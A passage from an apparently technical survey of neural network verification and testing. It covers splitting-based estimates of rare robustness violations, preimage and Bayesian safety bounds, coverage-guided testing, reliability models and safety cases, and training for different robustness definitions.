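Estimating p within 0.01 at 99% confidence means setting θ to 0.01 and requiring the right-hand side to be at most 0.01. This takes n ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 samples, regardless of the number of pixels or parameters. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes fewer than 50,000 samples in total, but reducing the error to 0.001 at 99% confidence takes about 2.65 million.

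An error of 0.01 is far too large for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 100,000, there is a 77% chance that 26,500 random inputs include no failure at all. When every test succeeds, one can get a sharper result, because a network with failure rate p produces n successes in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Excluding a failure rate of one in 100,000 at 99% confidence requires about 460,500 successes in a row. Excluding a rate of one in a trillion requires 4.6 trillion.

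### Estimating rare violations

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated such small probabilities with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951. The user chooses a probability distribution p(x) over the inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a norm ball, and a function s(x) that is negative when the property holds. For local robustness, s is the highest rival score minus the score of the original class. The quantity to estimate is the probability of a violation:

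I = P(s(x) ≥ 0)

The program starts with, say, 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% with the highest values of s, which are closest to a violation. The lowest s among those kept becomes the current level. The program copies the kept inputs until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. It repeats the selection and the moves until the level reaches zero. Each round multiplies the estimated probability of a violation by about one tenth, so twelve rounds correspond to a probability of 10^−12. That takes roughly 110 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would need a trillion runs on average to find one violation.

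If no violation exists, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a cut-off. In one MNIST experiment the cut-off was e^−250, or about 10^−109.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled all 500 properties and found that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation for each of the 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On a network with about two million parameters that classifies CIFAR-100 pictures (small photographs in 100 classes), each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling.

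A positive estimate always comes with an input that violates the property, so it proves that the network is not robust. An estimate of zero does not prove that the network is robust, because the samples can miss a violation. Suppose that s rises gently over most of the region to a peak of −0.1, but exceeds zero on a narrow spike elsewhere. The samples may all move towards the broad peak, and once the level has risen, they can no longer cross the region of low s that separates them from the spike. The estimates varied very little over 30 runs, but all 30 could have missed the same violations. Hoeffding's inequality can't be used to bound the error, because the copied inputs are not independent.

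### Proving the share of safe inputs

A proof can also bound the share of safe inputs. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) work backwards from an answer to its preimage, the set of all inputs in the region that produce it. Calculating the exact preimage takes exponential time, so they look for a simpler set that lies entirely inside it.

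For example, let x vary from −1 to 1, and let the right class lead its rival by 0.5 − ReLU(x). The right class wins when x is below 0.5, which is 75% of the region, but an ordinary verifier would only report a violation. ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, so the lead is at least −x/2. This proves that every input below 0 is safe, or 50% of the region. Splitting on the ReLU unit gives the exact lead, which is 0.5 where x is negative and 0.5 − x where x is positive, and this proves the full 75% safe.

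With more inputs, the pieces become polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. They don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. A quantitative property is the claim that at least a share p of the region gives the desired answer. Exact volumes take a lot of computation, so the program estimates them by sampling until the estimate reaches p. It then calculates the exact volume and returns "true" only if that also reaches p.

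Zhang and colleagues proved in this way that a small network assigns at least 95.2% of the positions in one parking lot to that lot. They also proved, in 5.6 seconds, that a collision-avoidance network gives the correct advice, "clear of conflict", in at least 90.8% of a set of situations where two aircraft are moving apart. Neither percentage needs a confidence level, but the first network has only two inputs and the second only four.

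For MNIST, they used a network with six layers of 100 units and let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. The next table gives the coverage, which is the share of safe inputs that the polytopes contain. The target was 75%. The later results are from *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version that makes better use of the constraints each split creates.

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes, 2023 | Coverage, 2023 | Polytopes, 2024 | Coverage, 2024 |
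|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 40 | 75.6% |
| 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 290 | 75.1% |
| 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 563 | 75.1% |

Every input in these polytopes is provably safe, but the coverage is only a sampling estimate. At a change of 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN gave no answer within its time limit of 300 seconds, whereas the preimage method took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, "up to sampling error". This result does not prove local robustness, because the polytopes may leave out a small part of the region that no sample hit.

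The 2023 paper explained that it added the exact check because sampled volumes cannot give a sound guarantee. The algorithm printed in *PREMAP* can answer "true" from an estimated volume alone, although the paper still states that the algorithm is sound. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, *PREMAP* reports a share of 90.0% against a target of 90%. With 10,000 samples, an estimate of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be slightly below the target.

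Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, acknowledge that the volumes "are not exact" and add confidence intervals. Their program, PREMAP2, also handles convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. They tested it on pictures of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, letting every pixel in a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels take any value. Within ten minutes per picture, PREMAP2 completed about three times as many non-trivial cases as the original.

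The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing ones and measures how much the result varies. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. But bootstrapping can't detect a failure missing from the original samples. If all 2,000 are safe, every redrawn set is safe too, and the interval shrinks to 100%. The calculation for unbroken successes still allows a failure rate of up to 0.23% at 99% confidence.

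Other recent work applies branch and bound directly to probabilities. The verifier in *BaB-prob* (2025) tries to prove that a network gives the same answer with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. One version adapts BaBSR, the Oxford rule for choosing which ReLU unit to split. On two toy networks, the verifier's results matched the known ground truth.

### A region that is 99.999% safe

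Even if a proof with no sampling error shows that a network classifies 99.999% of a norm ball correctly, an attacker can still search for the inputs it misclassifies. Random guessing finds one after 100,000 attempts on average, and the collision network was fast enough to evaluate that many inputs in about two milliseconds. An attack that follows the gradient needs far fewer attempts.

Unsafe inputs can also be close to the original input. In the earlier example of a weighted sum with 784 pixels and weights of size 0.1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can shift the sum by 0.78. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the shift they cause has a standard deviation of only 0.016. If the answer changes when the sum shifts by 0.069, a random change alters the answer about once in 100,000 times, so the region is 99.999% safe. But an attacker can alter the answer by moving each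 pixel by only 0.0009, so the maximum safe radius is less than a tenth of the region's radius.

In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues objected to the work of Webb and colleagues. They wrote that safety-critical applications usually need a worst-case analysis and that adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

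Webb and colleagues conceded that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, but argued that many faults arise by chance and that most applications can accept some risk. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Wang, Webb and Rainforth made the same argument in *Statistically robust neural network classification* (2021) and extended the measure from one input to a whole network. The paper's 2019 preprint presents the measure as a complement to worst-case robustness.

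The reply is convincing for sensor noise if the chosen distribution resembles the real noise. Sampling uniformly from a norm ball changes every pixel independently, which is a poor model of fog or dirt on a lens. PREMAP2 lets users give some inputs more weight than others, but users still have to know which faults are common. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the system makes a decision. A camera that records 30 pictures a second takes 100,000 in less than an hour, so even a failure rate of one in 100,000 may be too high for reliable use.

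### Sampling whole networks

Cardelli and colleagues studied a different probability, which concerns the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training uses Bayes' rule to update a prior distribution to a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. Drawing one set of weights from the posterior gives an ordinary network with fixed weights.

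For a region T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, probabilistic safety is the probability of drawing a network that is safe on all of T:

P_safe(T, S) = P(f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T)

where w stands for the random weights. No probability distribution over the inputs is involved. If P_safe is 0.97, then 97% of the networks have no adversarial example in the region, however hard an attacker looks. In this respect it is a much stronger statement than one about 97% of the inputs.

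However, a Bayesian network often predicts by combining the outputs of many sampled networks, and P_safe can then understate its safety. Suppose ten equally likely networks each fail on a different input. None is safe on the whole region, so P_safe is 0. But on any given input, at least nine of the ten are right, so a majority vote is always right.

Cardelli and colleagues draw networks from the posterior, check each one with a verifier for ordinary networks, and count how many are robust. Each sample therefore needs a full verification run. If a run takes one second, the 26,500 samples needed for an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence take more than seven hours for a single image. They accepted an error of 0.075 at 92.5% confidence, which needs at most 292 samples. They also used a method that stops earlier when the probability of robustness is close to 0 or 1. If it is clearly above 0.9, about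 180 samples are enough.

They used DeepGO to check networks with 512 hidden units that distinguish ones from sevens. DeepGO can handle only a few varying pixels, so they tested one small part of each image. They replaced DeepGO with gradient attacks for the full set of MNIST digits and for two classes of traffic signs, where the network had about 4.3 million parameters. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, these results may overstate robustness, and the stated confidence covers only sampling error.

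The results also depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly for such networks. With Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, the networks behaved almost identically, and the estimated robustness fell abruptly from 1 to 0 as the region grew. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples without assuming a particular shape for the posterior, the estimate changed smoothly. A probability of 0.97 therefore describes the approximate distribution used, and another approximation may give a different figure for the same data.

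### Adding up safe weights

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) replaced the estimate of P_safe with a proven lower bound. The paper's program draws a set of weights and puts a box around it, so that each weight can vary within an interval. It then uses interval arithmetic or linear bounds to limit what the network can output for any input in the region and any weights in the box. If every output within those limits is acceptable, all the networks in the box are safe. The program repeats this for many boxes and adds up the probabilities of the safe ones to get the lower bound.

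For example, a network might have a single weight w and output wx, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the output must be at least 0.5. Suppose w has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Every weight from 0.6 to 1.4 is safe, because the lowest output is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The weight falls in this box with a probability of 89.0%. The box from 1.4 to 1.8 is also safe and adds 5.4%, so P_safe is at least 94.4%.

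*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds an upper bound on P_safe by finding boxes of unsafe weights. In the example, every weight from 0.2 to 0.55 fails at x = 0.9, since the output is at most 0.495. This box has a probability of 3.5%, so P_safe is at most 96.5%, compared with an exact value of 96.2%.

Boxes must not overlap, or the program would count some weights twice. The 2020 algorithm checks the boxes, then merges those that overlap. If it merges two safe boxes by drawing a single box around both, the new box can contain unsafe weights. The algorithm as printed does not check merged boxes, so the guarantee depends on how the program merges them.

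Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units and four properties, such as never advising a descent in certain situations. With interval arithmetic, the lower bounds on P_safe ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999. Using linear bounds instead raised the lowest of these to 0.980 but took about five times as long.

On MNIST, more than half of 100 test images had a lower bound above 0.9 for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For a network with almost a million parameters, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. But the regions were tiny, since each pixel could change by at most 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for those with two. A change of 0.001 is less than one step in an 8-bit image, so the smaller region around an 8-bit image contains no others.

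One reason the regions are small is that the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights. With a million independent, normally distributed weights, a box with a total probability of 90% has to extend more than five standard deviations on either side of the mean for a typical weight. Every network in that box must be safe, which is possible only if the distribution is very narrow or the property is easy to satisfy.

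In their survey *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) wrote that certification of Bayesian neural networks does not scale beyond small networks, and warned that standard approximations of the posterior underestimate uncertainty. A distribution that is too narrow makes it easier to find safe boxes with a high probability, so a high certified P_safe may partly reflect a poor approximation.

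## Test coverage and reliability claims at Liverpool

Proofs and certified probability bounds both become impractical on large networks. Testing only requires running the network, so Xiaowei Huang's group at Liverpool and its collaborators also worked on testing. Huang and colleagues' 2018 survey of 202 papers explains how testing can support certification. Before a safety-critical product goes into use, its manufacturer has to convince an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that it behaves correctly. When no proof is available, test results can be part of the evidence. But no set of tests is exhaustive, so someone has to decide how many are enough. Software engineers often decide this by measuring coverage.

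### Coverage

Coverage is the share of requirements that a set of tests satisfies. For an ordinary program, the simplest requirement is that every statement runs at least once. This reveals little about a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

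These figures depend on the user's choice of the value a unit must exceed to count as on. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues considered neuron coverage too weak because a few training pictures can be enough to reach 100%. They turned to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed and avionics guidance uses for the most critical software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In their example, the decision is true when (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4.

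| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. In each pair, the two tests lead to different decisions.

Sun and colleagues treat each unit in a network as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of units in neighbouring layers if both units change in a specified way from one input to the other. A unit can switch on or off (a sign change, S), or its value can change by a large amount without the unit switching (a value change, V). Each unit in the pair can change in either way, which gives four criteria. The last two columns of the table show the results for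 ten small MNIST networks.

| Criterion | Unit in the earlier layer | Unit in the later layer | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | switches | switches | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| VS | changes value | switches | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| SV | switches | changes value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| VV | changes value | changes value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

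No other unit in the earlier layer may switch. Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a unit that switches must be on for one of the two inputs.

Unlike MC/DC, SS coverage does not establish that a unit has an independent effect, because it stops the other units in the same layer from switching but lets their values change. Sun and colleagues illustrate SS coverage on the small network from the survey with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The first hidden layer produces 0.4, 0 and 0 for the first input and 0, 2 and 0 for the second. Its first unit switches off, while the other two count as unchanged because they treat a sum of exactly 0 as on. In the next layer, the first unit's sum falls from 0.8 to −14, so that unit also switches off and the pair counts as covered. But switching off the earlier unit alone would lower the sum only to 0, which still counts as on. The later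 unit switches off because the second unit in the first hidden layer rises from 0 to 2.

### Concolic testing

Random inputs rarely satisfy such specific requirements. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) adapted a software-testing method whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Their tool, DeepConcolic, can start from a single picture. It runs the network on the tests it already has (the concrete part) and looks for an unmet requirement that one of them nearly satisfies, such as activating a unit whose sum is just below zero.

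In the symbolic part, DeepConcolic treats the input as unknown. It keeps each unit in the earlier layers on or off, as it was for the chosen test, and requires the selected unit to switch. With these states fixed, that part of the network is linear, so linear programming can find the closest input that meets these conditions. If this input is near enough to a correctly labelled picture, DeepConcolic adds it to the tests and starts again.

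For example, the third unit in the survey's small network has the sum −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0.6, 0.2) the sum is −0.4, so the unit is off. The closest input under L-infinity that switches it on is (0.4, 0.4), where the sum is 0 and each coordinate has moved by 0.2.

Finally, DeepConcolic compares the class of each test with that of the nearest labelled image and reports an adversarial example if the classes differ.

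On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage under L-infinity, while DeepXplore reached 80.8% to 82.7%. DeepXplore finished in seconds, though the experiments had a 12-hour time limit. The next table shows the share of DeepConcolic's tests that were adversarial. Boundary coverage requires tests that push each unit's value above or below set limits.

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
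|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not tested | not tested |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of these adversarial examples differed from the original by a single pixel, or by one step in an 8-bit image.

DeepConcolic can also look for pairs of inputs that refute a proposed Lipschitz constant. Around one MNIST image, the largest slope among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found slopes of up to 10.38. This is further evidence that a Lipschitz constant estimated from random samples can be far too low.

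Linear programming is too slow for very large networks, so *Testing Deep Neural Networks* uses a gradient search for VGG16. The search targeted SS coverage of 2,000 random pairs, each of two groups of units. Depending on group size, between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial. In one adversarial test, VGG16 labelled a traffic light as a lipstick.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

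Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing deep networks, and argued that increasing it does not necessarily uncover more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already raised a related objection.

The Edinburgh group's AND unit shows that a test can reach full coverage and still miss a fault. The test (1, 1) switches on the network's only unit, so coverage is 100%. The unit gives the right answer there, so the test doesn't reveal that it is wrong at (1, 0).

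DeepConcolic's own results support the objection. On MNIST, neuron coverage was almost the same under L-infinity and L0, at 97.6% and 95.9%, but the share of tests that were adversarial was 26 times as high under L-infinity. That share was much smaller for the stricter SS criterion than for neuron coverage, although the comparison is imperfect because the SS tests started from 1,000 images and covered only some of the units.

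The higher shares in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* also do not show that the coverage criterion helps find adversarial examples. The search deliberately looks for pairs of inputs that are close together but make some unit behave differently, which is already a good way to find such examples. Showing that the criterion helps would require a comparison with an equally long search that ignored coverage, and the paper reports no such comparison.

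Sun, Huang and Kroening defend structural criteria by arguing that neuron coverage ignores how one layer affects the next, so its failure does not discredit criteria that take this into account. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which Youcheng Sun co-wrote, argues that structural criteria are more likely to find a place in certification procedures because they resemble the established measures for ordinary software. This may well be true, but acceptance by regulators would not show that the criteria find faults. Coverage seems most useful for showing which parts of a network the tests have not yet exercised.

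### From tests to a failure rate

Even full coverage does not tell a user how often a network will fail in service. That depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the network will meet. If Op(x) is the density of this distribution, the probability of misclassification per random input is

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an underwater camera's classifier fails on 0.1% of pictures in clear water and 10% in murky water. If 5% of its pictures come from murky water, λ is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%.

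The direct way to estimate λ is to draw independent inputs from the profile and count the failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

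The tests must also be independent. Successive pictures from a camera are nearly identical, so 30,000 of them provide far less evidence than 30,000 separate scenes. Someone also has to know the right answer for every test.

### The Liverpool reliability model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, used a four-step model to try to get more evidence from each labelled input by also testing the region around it. Their running example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network must classify points in a square with sides of length 1.

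The first step divides the input space into cells small enough that all points in a cell have the same true class. The closest points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so the researchers used cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The second step estimates how often inputs will fall into each cell. A standard method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up.

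In the third step, the program runs the network on random points in each cell and records the share it misclassifies. This requires knowing the cell's true class, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a cell. If the labelled data in a cell all have the same label, that label is used. If their labels differ, the model conservatively sets the failure rate to 1. If the cell contains no labelled data, the network's most frequent answer there serves as the true class.

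The last step multiplies each cell's failure rate λᵢ by its share of use Opᵢ and adds up the results:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

For example, if three cells account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the use and have failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, λ is 1.27%. The unweighted average would be 3.7%.

| Data | Test error | Unweighted average | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
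| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the first three rows, the estimate of λ is lower than the test error. This is worrying because the model assumes that the data follow the operational profile, which would make the test error itself a direct estimate of λ. The empty cells are a more likely explanation for the low averages than the networks' robustness, which is the explanation Zhao and colleagues give. If the network misclassifies all of an empty cell, its own vote gives the cell the wrong label, and the cell's estimated failure rate is zero. This would also explain why the gap is nearly tenfold for sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and much smaller for dense data.

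The confidence bounds contain a separate error. For the Siemens example, the paper lists a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean, which would give a bound of about 0.009. Either the researchers did not take the square root of the variance, or the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

Pictures have far too many pixels for a complete grid of cells, so the researchers trained another network to compress each picture into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile in this smaller space. They then used the splitting method of Webb and colleagues to test norm balls around pictures from the most heavily used cells. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended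 the model by sampling the balls at random and calculating a confidence bound. This bound covers only the choice of balls and treats errors in the estimated profile and in each ball's failure rate as negligible.

### A safety case for an underwater vehicle

A failure rate is useful only if someone knows what rate is acceptable, so Dong and colleagues include their estimate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides the main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. British regulation requires a safety case for nuclear installations.

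Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks and then returns to its dock. It must find every item, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance and dock reliably. The researchers first went through the data passing between the vehicle's components and asked what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. If the object detector misclassified an object, for instance, the vehicle could plan a path too close to a pipe.

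They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. With probabilities attached, the tree can be used to convert a target for the whole vehicle into a target for the classifier. Suppose the vehicle comes too close only if the classifier errs and a sonar backup also fails, and that the backup fails once in 100 times. If the two fail independently, a target of one in 10,000 for the vehicle requires only one in 100 from the classifier. By the 3/n rule, supporting the classifier's target would take 300 successful tests instead of 30,000.

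Dong and colleagues suggested basing the vehicle's target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found that such data were lacking. The example therefore shows how the argument would work, but does not establish that the vehicle is safe enough. It covers only classification, leaving claims about object position, detection timing and tracking for later work.

The researchers could still use the reliability model to compare networks. For the underwater vehicle, training on attacked pictures lowered the estimated failure rate. For a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test pictures. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss this large can make a network less reliable even if it becomes more robust.

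### When local robustness does not carry over

Local robustness supports a reliability claim only if each tested region has a single, correctly identified true class and its weight matches how often inputs from that region occur in service. Zhao and colleagues base the first condition on common image collections, where the distance between pictures of different classes is much larger than the width of the usual norm balls. This observation covers only existing pictures, and a new one may lie closer to the boundary between classes.

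The second condition fails when the profile shifts. If the underwater camera moves to a site where half the pictures are murky, the network's failure rate rises from about 0.6% to about 5%, although the network has not changed and every local certificate is still valid. Earlier tests without failures no longer support the old claim, because their inputs came from a different distribution.

A shift can also change how inputs are distributed within each cell. The model assumes that this distribution is uniform, which is a poor assumption for murky water or fog. A kind of object missing from the data may also fall into cells to which the profile gives almost no weight.

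Dong and colleagues propose estimating the profile continuously during use and updating the safety case when it changes. This is practical because it doesn't require labels, but it detects a shift only after the vehicle has begun to encounter it. Measuring how well the network performs after the shift may still require new labelled data.

### Sponsorship and use

The British defence ministry supported the 2018 survey through its laboratory Dstl, where co-author James Sharp worked. It also partly sponsored the two testing papers from 2018 and the two on reliability, which carry a notice that they do not represent the ministry's views or policy.

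There is little evidence that regulators or companies had adopted the methods by 2026. In the version published in 2022, Dong and colleagues wrote that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components and that there was no commonly accepted way to certify them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) explains how to use DeepConcolic when designing safety-critical systems, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so. Published trials of the reliability model include a healthcare application as well as the two vehicles. None of these papers reports that a regulator has accepted such a failure rate as evidence.

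## Which robustness property to train for

A verifier can prove only what is true of a network, and networks trained in the usual way seldom have the robustness that people want to prove. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained two small classifiers, one on pictures of clothes and one on German traffic signs, and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test pictures. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the clothes network gave the right answer under every such change for 1.5% of the pictures, and the traffic-sign network for 0.5%. Networks therefore have to be trained for the property to be verified. Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least four properties, so the Edinburgh group, which presented the paper at CAV in 2022, asked which one to train for.

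### Four definitions

Let x̂ be the original input and y its correct class. Each definition is a condition that must hold for every input x within a distance ε of x̂.

| Property | Condition on every such x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness (CR) | argmax f(x) = y |
| Strong classification robustness (SCR) | f(x) gives class y a probability above η |
| Standard robustness (SR) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
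| Lipschitz robustness (LR) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖ |

CR is local robustness with the added requirement that the predicted label is correct. SCR implies CR if η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. With η = 0.4 this fails, because the correct class could have a probability of 0.42 and another class 0.45. LR implies SR with δ = εL, because no x is further than ε from x̂. SR does not imply LR, since the output may change by a small amount very abruptly.

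Neither SR nor LR implies, or is implied by, CR or SCR. The examples in the next table have two classes, with ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. The probability of the right class changes steadily between x̂ and another input x′, and stays the same beyond x′. The second and third rows use Casadio and colleagues' values for an image that could be a 7 or a 9.

| Probability at x̂ | Probability at x′ | Distance to x′ | CR | SCR | SR | LR |
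|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.1 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.1 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.1 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.01 | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Casadio and colleagues think SR gives the better result in the second and third rows. A little noise may reasonably change the class of a doubtful picture from 7 to 9, but it should not make an unsure network nearly certain. They recommend avoiding CR and SCR. This makes sense if someone uses the network's confidence, but if a car acts only on the winning class, the second row is the dangerous case.

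### Training for one property and testing another

To train for a property, the researchers added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = α · (loss on the data) + β · (penalty for violating the property)

They set α to 1 and β to 0.2, and calculated the penalty at inputs found by PGD, an attack that repeats the gradient-sign step several times. They could not train for CR this way because argmax has no useful gradient. The table shows the share of test pictures for which Marabou proved CR and SR.

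| Training | CR, clothes | SR, clothes | CR, signs | SR, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| For SCR | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| For SR | 2% | 65.8% | 3% | 24% |
| For LR | 34% | 100% | 4.5% | 97% |

Training for LR worked best, even though no network satisfied LR itself on any picture. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for the stronger property to prove the weaker one. But their experiments don't show whether LR did better because of the kind of property it is or because it was stricter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, LR limits the change in the output to 1, while their SR allows a change of 10. Training for SR with the tighter limit might have worked just as well.

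The results also show that a network can satisfy SR without making stable decisions. The traffic-sign network trained for LR satisfied SR on 97% of the pictures but kept the right class on only 4.5%. These networks produced scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, so two scores could each move by 10 and change places. The range of scores may also explain why training for SCR achieved so little, since a score above 0.52 does not ensure that a class has the highest score.

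Testing the networks with attacks gave a similar ranking. The network trained for LR withstood both SR and LR attacks better than the one trained for SR, and training for SCR did not help against SR attacks. Random sampling was nearly useless as a test, because almost every sampled input satisfied SR and SCR. Adding randomly altered pictures to the training data made the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. It helped an 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

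### Turning a rule into a loss

SR compares two outputs, so a programmer can write the penalty by hand. Doing so is more error-prone for rules with "if", "and" and "or". A differentiable logic automatically translates such rules into numerical functions, and the training program uses their gradients.

Suppose a network receives the distance d to an obstacle and sets a vehicle's speed v and braking force b. In suitable units, the rule is that if d ≤ 1, then v ≤ 0.5 and b ≥ 0.6. At d = 0.2, the network outputs v = 0.9 and b = 0.5, which violates both parts of the conclusion.

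DL2, a logic that Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, measures how badly a statement fails, with 0 for true. The statement a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0). "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such numbers is 0 only if both are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 as soon as one factor is. DL2 has no "if" or "not", so one rewrites "if A then B and C" as "either not A, or both B and C" and replaces "not d ≤ 1" with d > 1. Apart from a special term for d = 1 exactly, the result is

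max(1 − d, 0) × [max(v − 0.5, 0) + max(0.6 − b, 0)]

In the example this is 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.4. Driving more slowly or braking harder lowers it.

A fuzzy logic instead gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues calculate these values using tanh, a curve that levels off at 1. The statement a ≤ b has the value 1 − tanh(a − b) if a exceeds b, and 1 otherwise. The premise d ≤ 1 then has the value 1, v ≤ 0.5 has 0.62 and b ≥ 0.6 has 0.90. In the version called product logic, "and" multiplies the values, and "if P then Q" becomes 1 − P + PQ. The whole rule has the value 1 − 1 + 1 × 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.56, which is 0.44 below 1, the value for true.

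The two translations differ most near d = 1, where the rule stops applying. If the network gives the same answers at d = 0.99, it still violates the rule, but the DL2 loss falls to 0.005 while the product loss stays at 0.44. At d = 1.1 the rule no longer applies, and the DL2 loss is correctly 0. The product loss is still 0.40 because product logic treats "d ≤ 1" as 90% true, so it penalises some harmless behaviour.

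### Vanishing gradients

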